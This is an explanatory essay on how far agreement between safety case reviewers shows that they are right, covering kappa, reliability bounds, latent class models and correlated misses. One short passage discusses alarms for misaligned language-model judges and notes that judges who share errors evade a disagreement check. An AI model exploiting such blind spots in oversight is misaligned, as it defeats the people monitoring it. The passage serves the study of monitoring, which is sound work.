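# Agreement among safety case reviewers and what it shows about whether they are right

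## What safety case reviewers judge and why their agreement is used as a check

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Companies write safety cases for nuclear reactors, railways, aircraft and weapons, usually because a regulator or customer wants one before the system goes into service. Other people then judge whether the argument holds. They can rarely find out whether they were right, because they are judging how likely an accident is, and the accident will probably never happen. The usual check is therefore to have another reviewer judge the same case. If two competent reviewers reach the same conclusion, each seems more likely to be right. How much their agreement shows depends partly on what reviewers judge.

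### The argument and its reviewers

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates nuclear safety in the UK, divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence in *Safety cases*, its guide for inspectors. A claim is an assertion about safety, for instance that the fuel keeps its fission products sealed in during normal operation. Evidence is the facts that support the claim, such as test results, calculations and operating records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

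In a hypothetical example, a chemical plant has a trip function that shuts it down when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. The function consists of a pressure sensor, some software and a valve. The claim in the safety case is that the function fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which it has to act. As evidence, engineers simulated 400 demands, and the function worked every time. They also analyzed how each component could fail and what would catch the failure. A reviewer reads the safety case and judges it adequate.

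Real cases are far bigger. In *Safety Argumentation for a Nuclear Reactor Protection System*, Gao, Karpati and colleagues (2023) worked with an expert assessor on the trip function of a power reactor. Even a deliberately narrow claim, that no credible failure in the systems feeding signals to the protection system would cause a missed trip, branched quickly. They separated design from operation and maintenance, then split design into single random failures, systematic failures that can affect several components at once, and everything else. At the bottom of each branch, somebody has to decide whether the engineers' precautions are good enough, which Gao and colleagues describe as "typically an engineering judgment based on industry best practices".

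The first people to make such judgements work for the developer or operator, which owns the case and is called the dutyholder in UK nuclear regulation. They have to decide whether the document matches the plant as it stands and whether operators can use it to run the plant. According to ONR's summary, international nuclear standards also call for independent verification of the operator's safety assessment.

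A second reviewer often comes from outside the project. ISA Working Group's *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016), written by a group that four British engineering bodies support, says that an independent safety assessor (ISA) decides whether the case shows that the system is safe for its application and environment. Like the case itself, the assessor's conclusion must be backed by argument and evidence. Assessors choose how many strands of the argument to follow, and how far to follow each one, according to how likely the case is to contain serious errors and how much harm the system could do. The guidance warns against using the risk stated in the case to measure that harm, because a major error in the case may make a large risk look tiny, and a light reading would then miss the error. Because assessors choose what to examine, two of them can reach the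 same verdict after examining different parts of the document.

The regulator reviews the case last and has legal powers. Its inspectors decide whether the case is legally adequate. In the UK, an adequate case must show, among other things, that the operator has reduced risks as low as reasonably practicable. ONR tells inspectors to ask whether logical argument and evidence demonstrate safety, and not to insist on any particular notation. According to Gao and colleagues, a reviewer can end an assessment by agreeing with the applicant, disagreeing, or asking for more information.

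### Four things to agree about

"The reviewers agreed" can mean that they agreed on the verdict, a failure probability, a ranking of the hazards or a list of flaws in the case. The following example involves two assessors of the invented trip function.

| | Assessor A | Assessor B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Adequate | Adequate |
| Failure probability | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Hazards, worst first | Stuck valve, blocked sensor, software error, trip left bypassed | Trip left bypassed, software error, blocked sensor, stuck valve |
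| Flaws found | Tests used a clean sensor line | Failure analysis omits maintenance |

The two assessors reach the same verdict, but their probabilities differ by a factor of more than four, their rankings are exact opposites, and they identified none of the same flaws. A report that recorded only verdicts would show perfect agreement. If either assessor is right about what is wrong with the case, the other missed it.

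Agreement on one of the other three items doesn't imply agreement on the rest either. Suppose assessor C finds the same gap in the failure analysis as B did and puts the failure probability at 1 in 900. That is very close to B's figure, but it is above 1 in 1,000, so C rejects the case. Assessor D might rank the hazards just as A does but think each one ten times as likely. Two assessors might even give the same probability but differ in confidence, with one almost certain that the true figure is below 1 in 1,000 and the other thinking this only slightly more likely than not.

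The licensing of the Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s shows that regulators can reach a verdict without establishing how probable it is that a safety claim is true. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, recount that the software in the reactor's primary protection system was originally supposed to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands. Nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported that figure. A review of the wider plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software and could support a stronger claim. The regulators accepted the revised figure, although the dispute over the original one remained unsettled. According to Bishop and colleagues, there was no clear answer to how confident the assessor had been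 in either figure.

Assessors probably have the most room to differ when they list flaws. Gao and colleagues expect that different teams would build different safety cases from the same input, and they suggest that assessors test a submitted argument by building their own. Two assessors who did this would look for flaws in different places.

### Reliability, validity and the missing criterion

Statisticians distinguish between reliability and validity. Reliability is how far judgements are repeatable across assessors or occasions, whether or not they are correct. Validity is how far they track what they are meant to measure, which for a safety case means either the actual risk or the actual soundness of the argument. Measuring validity requires a criterion, an independent measure of the truth against which to score the judgements. Gwet (2021), in *Handbook of Inter-Rater Reliability*, a standard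 text on measuring agreement, calls the criterion a "gold standard" and warns that raters who often agree may often be agreeing on the wrong category. Gwet adds that for some judgements, such as the quality of service in a shop, no true score exists. By contrast, the trip function in a safety case does have some probability of failing when called on, but that probability is hard to determine.

Testing is the obvious way to find out, and the arithmetic of testing is short. Suppose the function fails on each demand with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it survives n demands in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure probability is below p, testers need n large enough that a function as bad as p would get through unscathed no more than 5% of the time:

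(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The multiplier is 3 because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. A claimed failure probability of 1 in 1,000 therefore requires about 3,000 demands without failure. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) shows in a table that each tenfold improvement in the claim needs ten times the testing, and that 99% confidence raises the multiplier from 3 to 4.6.

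The invented plant had 400 tests without a failure. By the same formula, they support a failure probability below about 1 in 133, at 95% confidence. The claimed 1 in 1,000 is lower by a factor of about seven. Support for that difference has to come from the failure analysis, so it depends on how reviewers judge that analysis.

The formula also holds only under strict conditions. Ladkin and Littlewood require that testers detect every failure and that the test inputs follow the same distribution as the inputs in future use. A trip function is a relatively favourable case because protection software that returns to a fixed starting state after each demand often comes close to the independence required by the mathematics (Ladkin 2015, *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*). But hidden dependencies on the software's surroundings can invalidate the result. Ladkin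 describes a developer who assured assessors that a piece of software did not use GPS signals and that the team had explicitly tried to avoid doing so. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended. The developer's judgement could be checked against a criterion in this case because somebody had thought of using a jammer.

If testing falls short, an accident-free service record adds only weak evidence that the safety function is as reliable as claimed. Suppose pressure in the vessel passes the limit once a year and the plant runs for thirty years. If the claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is true, the chance of a clean record is 97%. If the function is ten times worse than claimed, the chance is still 74%.

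A failure would be stronger evidence, though weaker than people tend to assume. The chance of at least one failure in thirty demands is 3% if the claim is true and 26% if the function is ten times worse, so a failure is nearly nine times as likely in the second case. Someone who initially thought the claim twenty times as likely as that alternative would still think it more than twice as likely after the accident. With a hundred such plants, all with honest and correct safety cases, there is a 95% chance that at least one trip function fails during the thirty years, so the accident would embarrass that plant's reviewers without showing that they had made a mistake.

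These reliability targets are modest compared with those for civil aircraft, where critical systems are usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed that testing falls far short of demonstrating such reliability. They modelled an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate. After seeing the program run for some time without failing, this observer should give even odds that it will run for the same time again. The observer would therefore have to watch a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years, to give even odds of another billion. Anyone who wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours after testing for only a thousand must more or less believe that claim before testing begins.

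Experience with a fleet gives only limited evidence that a system is safe enough. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that a system that just meets the aircraft requirement has about a 10% chance of causing a catastrophic failure somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over thirty years. By the same calculation, a system five times worse than required would still have about a 60% chance of causing no catastrophic failures in the fleet over that period.

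A good development method also cannot replace observation of the product. If a method has produced successful systems in all n of its uses, and we started with no opinion about it, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, well short of what an ultra-reliable system needs. The same calculation would apply to a reviewer whose last ten approvals were all correct, if someone could establish that they were.

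Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even developers who did build a system with ultra-high dependability would not know they had succeeded until after a very great deal of operational use. About twenty years later, they returned to the question in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found the basic message still valid. Faster computers had made long simulated tests feasible, but it was now uncertain whether the test equipment and the means of recognising a failure could be trusted. They denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish, since this varies with the system and the budget. They also complained that the profession had collected little hard evidence on whether its recommended practices deliver the reliability that standards associate with them.

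Sizewell B is an exception, because testing later provided a criterion of sorts. Bishop and colleagues report that, after the reactor was licensed, extensive and statistically representative testing supported the claim of 1 in 1,000 for the protection software with high confidence. This was possible because the target was modest enough to test and somebody paid for the tests, but the result came too late to help the people who had to make the licensing decision.

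### Measuring agreement

Agreement between two assessors needs no such wait, and there are standard ways to put a number on it. The simplest is the percentage of items on which they give the same answer. Its weakness is that two people who answer at random will also coincide fairly often, especially when there are few possible answers. The kappa coefficient, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

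κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed proportion of agreement, and Pₑ is the proportion expected by chance, given how often each assessor uses each answer. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Suppose assessors A and B each judge the same 100 claims from a large safety case.

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| A rejects | 5 | 5 | 10 |
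| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two reviewers give the same answer on 90 claims, so Pₒ is 0.90. Each accepts 90% of the time, so by chance they would both accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the claims and both reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, which makes Pₑ 0.82. Kappa is therefore 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. Most of the 90% agreement comes from both reviewers accepting nearly every claim. They agree on five of the fifteen claims that at least one of them rejects.

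Kappa also depends on how common each category is. If the same two assessors had both accepted 45 claims, both rejected 45 and disagreed on the other ten, raw agreement would again be 90%, but chance agreement would be only 50% and kappa would be 0.80. Gwet lists this sensitivity among kappa's paradoxes. Most claims in a competently written safety case are presumably acceptable, and that alone can keep kappa low. When the answers are ordered, as with "reject", "more information needed" and "accept", weighted versions of kappa give partial credit for answers that are close.

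Assessors rarely give exactly the same number for a judgement such as a failure probability, so the usual measure of agreement is the intraclass correlation. This is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items rather than from the raters. Suppose several assessors estimate failure probabilities for a set of trip functions, on a scale where one unit is a factor of ten. If differences between the functions account for a variance of 0.6, habitual differences between assessors for 0.2 and leftover scatter for another 0.2, the intraclass correlation is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.6. Some researchers leave out the habitual differences, which raises the figure to 0.75, because they regard an assessor who is always more pessimistic by the same factor as consistent. But when a decision depends on whether the probability is above or below 1 in 1,000, the habitual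 differences should be included because they can move an estimate across that threshold.

The result also depends on which functions are in the set. If the functions were very similar, with a variance between them of only 0.1, the result would be 0.2 for the same assessors with the same scatter.

None of these quantities depends on whether the reviewers are right. If all 85 claims that A and B both accepted were unsound, kappa would still be 0.44.

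### Why agreement fills the gap, and what else it is good for

People can nevertheless measure agreement between reviewers in practice. A second review takes some weeks of an expert's time, whereas a test of 3,000 realistic demands may need a purpose-built rig, and a billion hours of operation is not feasible. The result is available as soon as the second report arrives, before the decision rather than decades after it. It also looks objective because it is a number calculated from a formula, and whoever calculates it needs no view on whether the plant is safe.

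Agreement among reviewers also has uses that need no criterion. If two applicants submit equivalent evidence and one inspector passes the first while another turns away the second, something has gone wrong, whatever the true risk of either plant. Consistent reviewing also helps applicants plan. ONR describes its Safety Assessment Principles, the main text its inspectors work from, as a framework for consistent regulatory judgements. It has been revising them this year, and ONR's *Consultation Document* (2026) gives as one reason that simpler wording will help inspectors apply the principles consistently. Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026) gave December as the publication date for the final version. The ISA Working Group also wanted a consistent approach across all safety cases.

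Agreement is also used to hold assessors accountable. When an assessor has to write down the reasons for a verdict, a second assessor can retrace them, and if the two disagree, a manager or a court has something specific to ask about. Gwet explains that reliability in this sense matters because it makes reviewers interchangeable, so people can use the ratings without asking who produced them.

Treating agreement as evidence that the verdict is correct goes further than the other uses of agreement and can conflict with them. The ISA Working Group lists multiple reviewers among the more rigorous ways to check documentation, largely because a second reader notices what the first one missed. In the invented case, A's complaint about the clean sensor line and B's about maintenance are more useful together than two copies of either, although a measure of agreement on flaws would give the pair a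 score of zero. By contrast, an inspectorate that trains everyone on one checklist will treat applicants more evenly, and its kappa will probably rise. But if the checklist leaves out trips that somebody bypassed for maintenance and forgot to restore, its inspectors will also tend to agree that the plant is safe without having checked for them.

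## What agreement and disagreement between assessors imply about error

When two assessors reach opposite verdicts on the same claim, at least one is wrong, even if nobody learns which. Disagreement therefore sets a minimum on the amount of error. Agreement sets no such limit, because assessors who agree may both be right or both be wrong. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes this asymmetry for a test with no answer key. If two experts disagree on any question, they cannot both have perfect scores, but if they agree on every question, any score from zero to perfect remains possible.

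### Counting errors from disagreements

Suppose two assessors accept or reject each claim in a safety case and give opposite verdicts on a share d of the claims. On each of those claims, exactly one of them is wrong. On the other claims they are either both right or both wrong. If b is the share of claims on which both are wrong, their two error rates add up to d + 2b, so

average error rate = d/2 + b.

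Nobody can observe b, the share of claims both assessors get wrong, without a criterion. But b must lie between 0 and 1 − d, where d is the share of claims they disagree on, so their average error rate is between d/2 and 1 − d/2. Assessors who disagree on 30% of claims have an average error rate between 15% and 85%. The limits move apart as d falls, reaching 0% and 100% at full agreement. Assessors A and B, who gave different answers on 10 of 100 claims, made between 10 and 190 mistakes in total.

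The minimum applies to the average, so one of the two assessors may have made all the mistakes. It still holds when there are more than two possible answers. If assessors can ask for more information as well as accept or reject, they can disagree and both be wrong. *How many classifiers do we need?* (2024), a paper on combining classification programs, splits half the disagreement rate into cases where one classifier errs alone and cases where both err differently, and the second kind only adds to the total error. Numerical estimates have a similar minimum. A's and B's figures for the trip function, 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 1,100, differ by a factor of about 4.5, so at least one of them is off by a factor of 2.1 or more, the square root of 4.5.

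All of this assumes that there is a right answer and both assessors are answering the same question. Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, points out that a jury's verdict can be correct in two senses. If a guilty defendant goes free because the prosecution lacked proof, the jury applied the law correctly but got the facts wrong. Safety cases have the same ambiguity, since the argument can be bad even if the plant is safe. If one assessor judges the argument and the other judges the plant, they can disagree without either being mistaken.

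Where the assumption holds, disagreement can show that at least one assessor is not accurate enough. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) applies this idea to language models that grade other language models. Suppose a user needs two judges who are each right at least 90% of the time. If they disagree on more than 20% of accept/reject decisions, at least one of them must fall short. But two judges who make all the same mistakes never disagree, so this check would miss their errors.

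### Ratings and the attenuation bound

For ratings on a scale, the usual limit concerns the correlation between a rating and the truth. Imagine that each rating consists of a part that all the assessors have in common and some private scatter, which is unrelated to the truth and to anyone else's scatter. Reliability, r, is the share of the variation that comes from the common part. If c is the correlation between the common part and the truth, then the correlation between one assessor's ratings and the truth is

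v = c√r.

Since c is at most 1, v is at most √r. The scatter weakens whatever relation the common part has to the truth, an effect psychologists call attenuation. With a reliability of 0.27, no assessor's ratings can correlate with the truth at more than 0.52. Reliability puts no useful lower limit on v, because c can be zero or negative, so even perfectly reliable assessors might all rank the hazards in exactly the wrong order.

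An assessor can also be consistently optimistic and still correlate perfectly with the truth. If every failure probability they give is ten times too small, the correlation on a logarithmic scale is still 1. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, writes validity as a similar product of correlations but warns that the justification for using correlations comes from selection problems, such as choosing whom to hire. A reviewer deciding whether a function meets a threshold faces a different problem.

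The bound also holds only if the assessors are equally good. Suppose five people rate a set of hazards. Four of them learned the same rule of thumb, which is unrelated to the real risk, and their ratings correlate at 0.45 with one another. The fifth rates every hazard correctly, and those ratings have zero correlation with each of the others' ratings. Six of the ten pairs therefore correlate at 0.45 and four at zero, for an average of 0.27. Anyone who applied the bound to that average would conclude that no rater's correlation with the truth could exceed 0.52, but the fifth rater's is 1. A manager who used agreement to identify and remove poor raters would remove the fifth rater first.

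Errors that run in opposite directions can also break the √r bound. If one assessor overrates software hazards and another underrates them by the same amount, both can correlate with the truth at 0.80 while correlating with each other at only 0.27. The √r ceiling therefore depends on a particular model of error, whereas d/2 follows from counting alone.

### What averaging a panel removes

Averaging the ratings of several assessors reduces the scatter. If k assessors fit the model above, the reliability of their average is

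R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which Spearman and Brown published separately in 1910. When r is 0.27, five assessors have a joint reliability of 0.65 and twenty have 0.88. The highest possible correlation with the truth rises from 0.52 for one assessor to 0.81 for five and 0.94 for twenty.

But the panel only comes close to that ceiling if the common part of the ratings is right. The panel's average correlates with the truth at c√R, where c is the correlation between the common part and the truth, and R is the reliability of the average. This approaches c as the panel grows. If c is 0.6, the correlation is 0.31 for one assessor and 0.48 for five, and adding more assessors cannot raise it above 0.6.

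The same thing happens with numerical estimates. Martini and Sprenger (2015), in *Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise*, review models in which each estimate scatters independently around the true value. If each has variance σ², the expected squared error of the average is σ²/k. Add a bias β that every assessor has, and it becomes

β² + σ²/k.

Suppose estimates of a failure probability, again measured in factors of ten, scatter with a standard deviation of 0.5, about a factor of three, and also share an optimistic bias of 0.5. The typical error of one assessor is then a factor of 5.1. Averaging the estimates of ten assessors reduces it to 3.3, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 3.2, after which adding more assessors barely helps. The scatter of the average, however, shrinks to about 12% with a hundred assessors. Two panels of that size would therefore nearly always agree closely,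 even though both would estimate a failure probability about three times too low.

Biases that differ between assessors are less of a problem because they can partly cancel. Martini and Sprenger give the example of an environmentalist and a company employee who honestly estimate a development's effect on a habitat from the same information but err in opposite directions.

Martini and Sprenger also discuss giving better assessors more weight. For yes/no forecasts by independent forecasters, with both answers equally likely beforehand, the best weight is proportional to the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the chance that the forecaster is right. By this rule, someone who is right 90% of the time outweighs five people who disagree with them and are each right 60% of the time, whereas a majority vote would side with the five. The rule is difficult to apply because it requires knowing how often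 each forecaster is right.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

If assessors err independently, agreement can provide an estimate of accuracy, and not only a limit. Take two assessors who are each right with probability p. They agree when both are right, which has probability p², or both wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². The rate of agreement is therefore

a = p² + (1 − p)², which gives p = ½(1 ± √(2a − 1)).

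If the assessors agree on 82% of claims, p is either 0.9 or 0.1. We can't tell which from the verdicts alone, because reversing every verdict would leave the agreement unchanged. To choose 0.9, we have to assume that the assessors do better than chance.

Spencer applied this reasoning to a study of 290 criminal trials in four American jurisdictions in 2000 and 2001, in which the judges reported what verdict they would have given without a jury. Judge and jury agreed in 77% of the trials, against 62% expected by chance. Spencer used the formula to estimate that the juries were right 87% of the time. The counting argument alone shows that judges and juries together averaged no more than 88.5%. Assuming independence therefore does little to lower that limit, but it adds the claim that the true figure is close to it.

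Spencer regarded the 87% estimate of jury accuracy as optimistic. Judge and jury see the same evidence, and a case that is hard for one is often hard for the other. If this raises their rate of agreement by 6.5 percentage points, the estimate falls to 82%, and an increase of 13.7 points lowers it to 76%. Judges may also be more accurate than juries. If they are ten points more accurate, the estimate for juries is again 82%.

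Stronger dependence can make the formula useless. Suppose two assessors are each right 60% of the time, and in 80% of cases both adopt one common opinion, which is also right 60% of the time. In the other 20% they judge independently and agree 52% of the time. Their total agreement is

0.80 + 0.20 × 0.52 = 0.904.

From this, the formula gives an accuracy of 95% and implies that only about 0.3% of the verdicts they agree on are wrong, when the real figure is 39%.

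Some weaker assumptions give bounds instead of estimates. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) asked whether programs that classify text had become more accurate than the people who labelled the data. They proved that if assessors tend to be right on the same items, the average accuracy of a large panel is at most the square root of its average agreement. At 82% agreement the bound is 90.6%, only slightly tighter than the 91% from counting disagreements.

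Xu and colleagues also show that an assessor's accuracy is at least as high as their agreement with a second assessor. This lower bound assumes that, when the second assessor is wrong, the first gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. With accept/reject verdicts, that means being right on more than half of the other's mistakes. In the common-opinion example, each assessor is right on only 12% of the other's mistakes, so the condition fails. Applying the bound anyway would put their accuracy at 90% or more, when it is 60%. The condition therefore rules out the kind of shared error that a second reviewer of a safety case ought to worry about.

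### Latent class models

With a third assessor, one can drop the assumption that everyone is equally accurate. If two independent assessors have accuracies p₁ and p₂, whether the claim is sound or not, their agreement satisfies

2a − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

Suppose A and B agree on 74% of claims, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Doubling each proportion and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two figures that involve A and dividing by the third gives 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, which is (2p₁ − 1)², where p₁ is the probability that A is right. So A is right 90% of the time. The same steps, which require no answer key, give 80% for B and 70% for C.

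Latent class models extend this to assessors who accept unsound claims at a different rate than they reject sound ones. Separating the two rates matters because, if 95 of 100 claims are sound, two assessors who accept everything are 95% accurate but find none of the flaws. A latent class model treats each claim's true status as a hidden category. Fitting the model means finding the share of sound claims and each assessor's two error rates that best explain the observed answers. Dawid and Skene published a method for this in 1979. It estimates each item's status from the assessors' answers, estimates the error rates from those statuses, uses the error rates to revise the statuses, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

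Three assessors are just enough to estimate the model's seven unknowns, because their accept/reject answers can form eight patterns, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. Two assessors give only three numbers for five unknowns. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two assessors can be enough if they assess two populations that differ in how common the condition is. If the error rates are the same in both populations, there are six numbers for six unknowns. Spencer describes an application to 411 burglary and car theft trials, in which the estimated chance that a judge would convict an innocent defendant was zero, with a standard error of 40 percentage points. That estimate would be too imprecise to be of much use even if every assumption had been correct.

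In their basic form, both methods assume that assessors err independently once the true status of the item is fixed. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (Pepe and Janes, 2007) derives explicit formulas for three medical tests and concludes that the estimates have no basis when this assumption fails. If the three assessors above keep their accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, but B and C share some mistakes and so agree on 80% of claims instead of 62%, the calculation gives about 75% for A, 97% for B and 82% for C. A is the most accurate assessor but gets the lowest estimate, because the calculation counts the extra agreement between B and C as evidence that they are accurate.

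Real data show the same tendency. Spencer compares latent class estimates with the true error rates for three hearing tests on 666 people, for whom a reliable diagnosis was also available.

| Hearing test | False alarms: model | False alarms: actual | Missed cases: model | Missed cases: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9% | 40.1% | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| 2 | 13.3% | 36.0% | 23.8% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 31.2% | 53.7% | 10.2% | 24.9% |

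In another study that Spencer reports, researchers asked 954 University of Maryland graduates about bad grades, using three wordings of the question, and then checked their records. For two of the wordings, the model estimated that only 1% or 2% of the graduates with a bad grade had failed to admit it, but the records showed that about a quarter had.

Spencer explains that the model constructs its hidden category from the answers alone, and in effect the category it constructs is the one that makes the errors look smallest. A graduate who denies a bad grade three times is classed with the people who never had one. Likewise, if reviewers all overlooked the same flaw, the model would class the claim as "sound" and count their answers as correct. Spencer proved that under fairly general conditions the model's estimates of the error rates are too low, and published a journal version of the work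 in 2012. The result is less clear-cut when the model also uses other information about each case. For the judges in the jury study, the estimated 37% rate of convicting the innocent could be too high or too low.

Statisticians have tried to repair the method by adding dependence to the model. Albert and Dodd's *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (2004) examines these attempts, and Spencer cites it on how hard such models are to pin down in practice. Checking a model's fit is not much of a safeguard either. With three assessors and seven unknowns, the model uses up all the information in the answers, leaving nothing to test it with. *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*, by van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues, studied whether goodness-of-fit tests detect violations of independence and, as its title indicates, reported problems.

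### Reciprocal scoring

Forecasters usually earn rewards for predictions that come true, but this doesn't work when the outcome won't be known for a century, or ever. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes rewarding agreement instead, by recruiting forecasters with good records, dividing them into separate groups, and paying each forecaster according to how close they come to the other group's median answer. If a forecaster expects the other group to work hard and get near the truth, their best guess at that group's answer is their own best estimate of the truth.

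The method can also reward people for doing nothing. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who must predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize only if they all give the same number. They might all research the question and answer 500 million, but they would do equally well if they all answered 100 million after a quick search, or zero with no effort. To rule this out, Karger and colleagues assume that everyone knows at least one forecaster will research the question properly, and that everyone who does so expects the others to reach the same answer.

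Their mathematical model also assumes that each forecaster receives unbiased information, which scatters around the true value independently of what the others receive. This assumption fails when reviewers share a blind spot, and reciprocal scoring then makes the problem worse. Suppose an assessor thinks a trip function fails on 1 in 300 demands because operators sometimes leave it bypassed, but expects the other panel to overlook this and answer 1 in 2,000. The assessor will score better by writing 1 in 2,000.

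Karger and colleagues recognise the problem. They address expected bias by recruiting forecasters with strong records, so that nobody has reason to expect it. For private knowledge, they suggest large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. That calculation also depends on independence. If the 50 people search in the same places, the chance that they all miss it might be close to 90%.

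In the main experiment, 1,284 members of the public forecast things like the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases a few weeks ahead. People rewarded for matching a panel of top forecasters were about as accurate as people rewarded for matching reality, and both groups beat a control group with no reward for accuracy. The group rewarded for matching reality did slightly better on a secondary measure that used the whole range of each forecast. This is decent evidence that people try to find the truth when they think a good panel will find it. But the researchers rewarded the panel itself for matching reality, so the experiment did not test what happens when two panels only predict each other.

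Karger and colleagues did use such a loop in a second study, where two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how various policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. The teams converged, and the researchers judge that the resulting recommendations held up in hindsight. But they could not score the estimates directly, because nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy the government did not adopt.

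### Whether experts have to agree

The psychologist Hillel Einhorn argued in 1974 that agreement between experts is a necessary condition of expertise. If two people who claim the same expertise keep contradicting each other, at least one of the claims looks doubtful. Two assessors who are each right 90% of the time must agree at least 80% of the time, so if they agree less often than that, at least one of them is right less than 90% of the time.

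It seems correct to require that a group of experts agree with each other. Using agreement to test one person is riskier, because that person may be the only expert in the group. The requirement also doesn't imply that agreement is enough to establish expertise, although researchers may be tempted to use it that way once they start treating the consensus as a substitute for the right answer.

David Weiss and James Shanteau objected to that substitution in 2004. As Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, summarise the objection, people may simply agree on poor answers. Weiss and Shanteau had proposed an alternative in 2003 that ignores what other people think. An expert should respond differently to things that differ and similarly to things that are alike, so they measured

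index = discrimination / inconsistency.

Each assessor judges every item more than once. Discrimination is the variance between the assessor's average answers for different items, multiplied by the number of repetitions. Inconsistency is the variance between repeated answers to the same item. An assessor who guesses at random has a ratio of discrimination to inconsistency of around 1.

The index has an obvious weakness when the assessor is consistently wrong. In the following example, two assessors each judge three trip functions twice. The numbers are powers of ten, so 3 means the function fails on 1 in 1,000 demands.

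| | True value | Assessor E | Assessor F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function 1 | 2 | 1.7, 2.3 | 3.9, 4.1 |
| Function 2 | 3 | 2.7, 3.3 | 2.9, 3.1 |
| Function 3 | 4 | 3.7, 4.3 | 1.9, 2.1 |
| Index | | 11 | 100 |

E's ratings are right on average, with some scatter. F rates the functions in reverse order of safety, perhaps because F trusts thick documentation and the least safe function has the most of it. Both have a discrimination of 2, but inconsistency is 0.18 for E and 0.02 for F, so F's score is nine times as high.

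Weiss and colleagues accept that an assessor who consistently responds to an irrelevant feature can score highly on the Weiss-Shanteau index, and they call a high score necessary but not sufficient for good performance. Einhorn's condition has much the same limitation, except that it concerns agreement with other people and the index concerns agreement with oneself.

When Weiss and colleagues tested the index on mental arithmetic and golf putting, where they knew the right answers, closeness to the group's average answer tracked accuracy better than the index did. They attribute this to people doing these tasks reasonably well. The index also requires repeated judgements of the same material under comparable conditions. That is feasible for sums, but a reviewer who has spent several weeks on a safety case will remember their verdict the second time.

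## How assessors come to make the same mistakes

Estimates of accuracy based on agreement usually assume that assessors err independently. Keeping assessors apart does not guarantee this. Two assessors from different firms who review the same safety case without talking to each other cannot copy each other, but they can still miss the same flaws, because some flaws are hard for everyone to find.

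### Flaws that are hard for everyone

The mathematics of shared mistakes comes from software engineering. Some engineers hoped to make critical programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a majority vote on the results. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that such programs tend to fail on the same inputs even if the teams have no contact, because some inputs are harder for programmers to handle correctly than others. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the same reasoning to the search for faults in a finished program, which is closer to what a reviewer does.

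Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen reviewer misses a particular flaw. Two reviewers who work separately both miss that flaw with probability θ². But θ varies from flaw to flaw, so for a flaw picked at random

P(both miss) = E(θ²) = [E(θ)]² + Var(θ).

If the reviewers' misses were independent, the chance that both miss a flaw would equal the squared mean. The variance is the amount added because some flaws are harder to find than others, and it is zero only if all flaws are equally hard to find.

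Suppose a safety case contains 100 flaws, of which 90 are easy to find and 10 are hard. A reviewer misses each easy flaw with probability 0.1 and each hard flaw with probability 0.9, and so misses 18 flaws on average. The next table shows how many flaws no one in a group finds.

| Reviewers | Missed by all | Predicted by independence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 9% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 7.4% | 0.6% |
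| 12 | 2.8% | practically 0% |

If we learn that one reviewer missed a flaw, the chance that another missed it too rises from 18% to 50%, because the flaw is probably one that is hard to find. This happens even if the reviewers never communicate.

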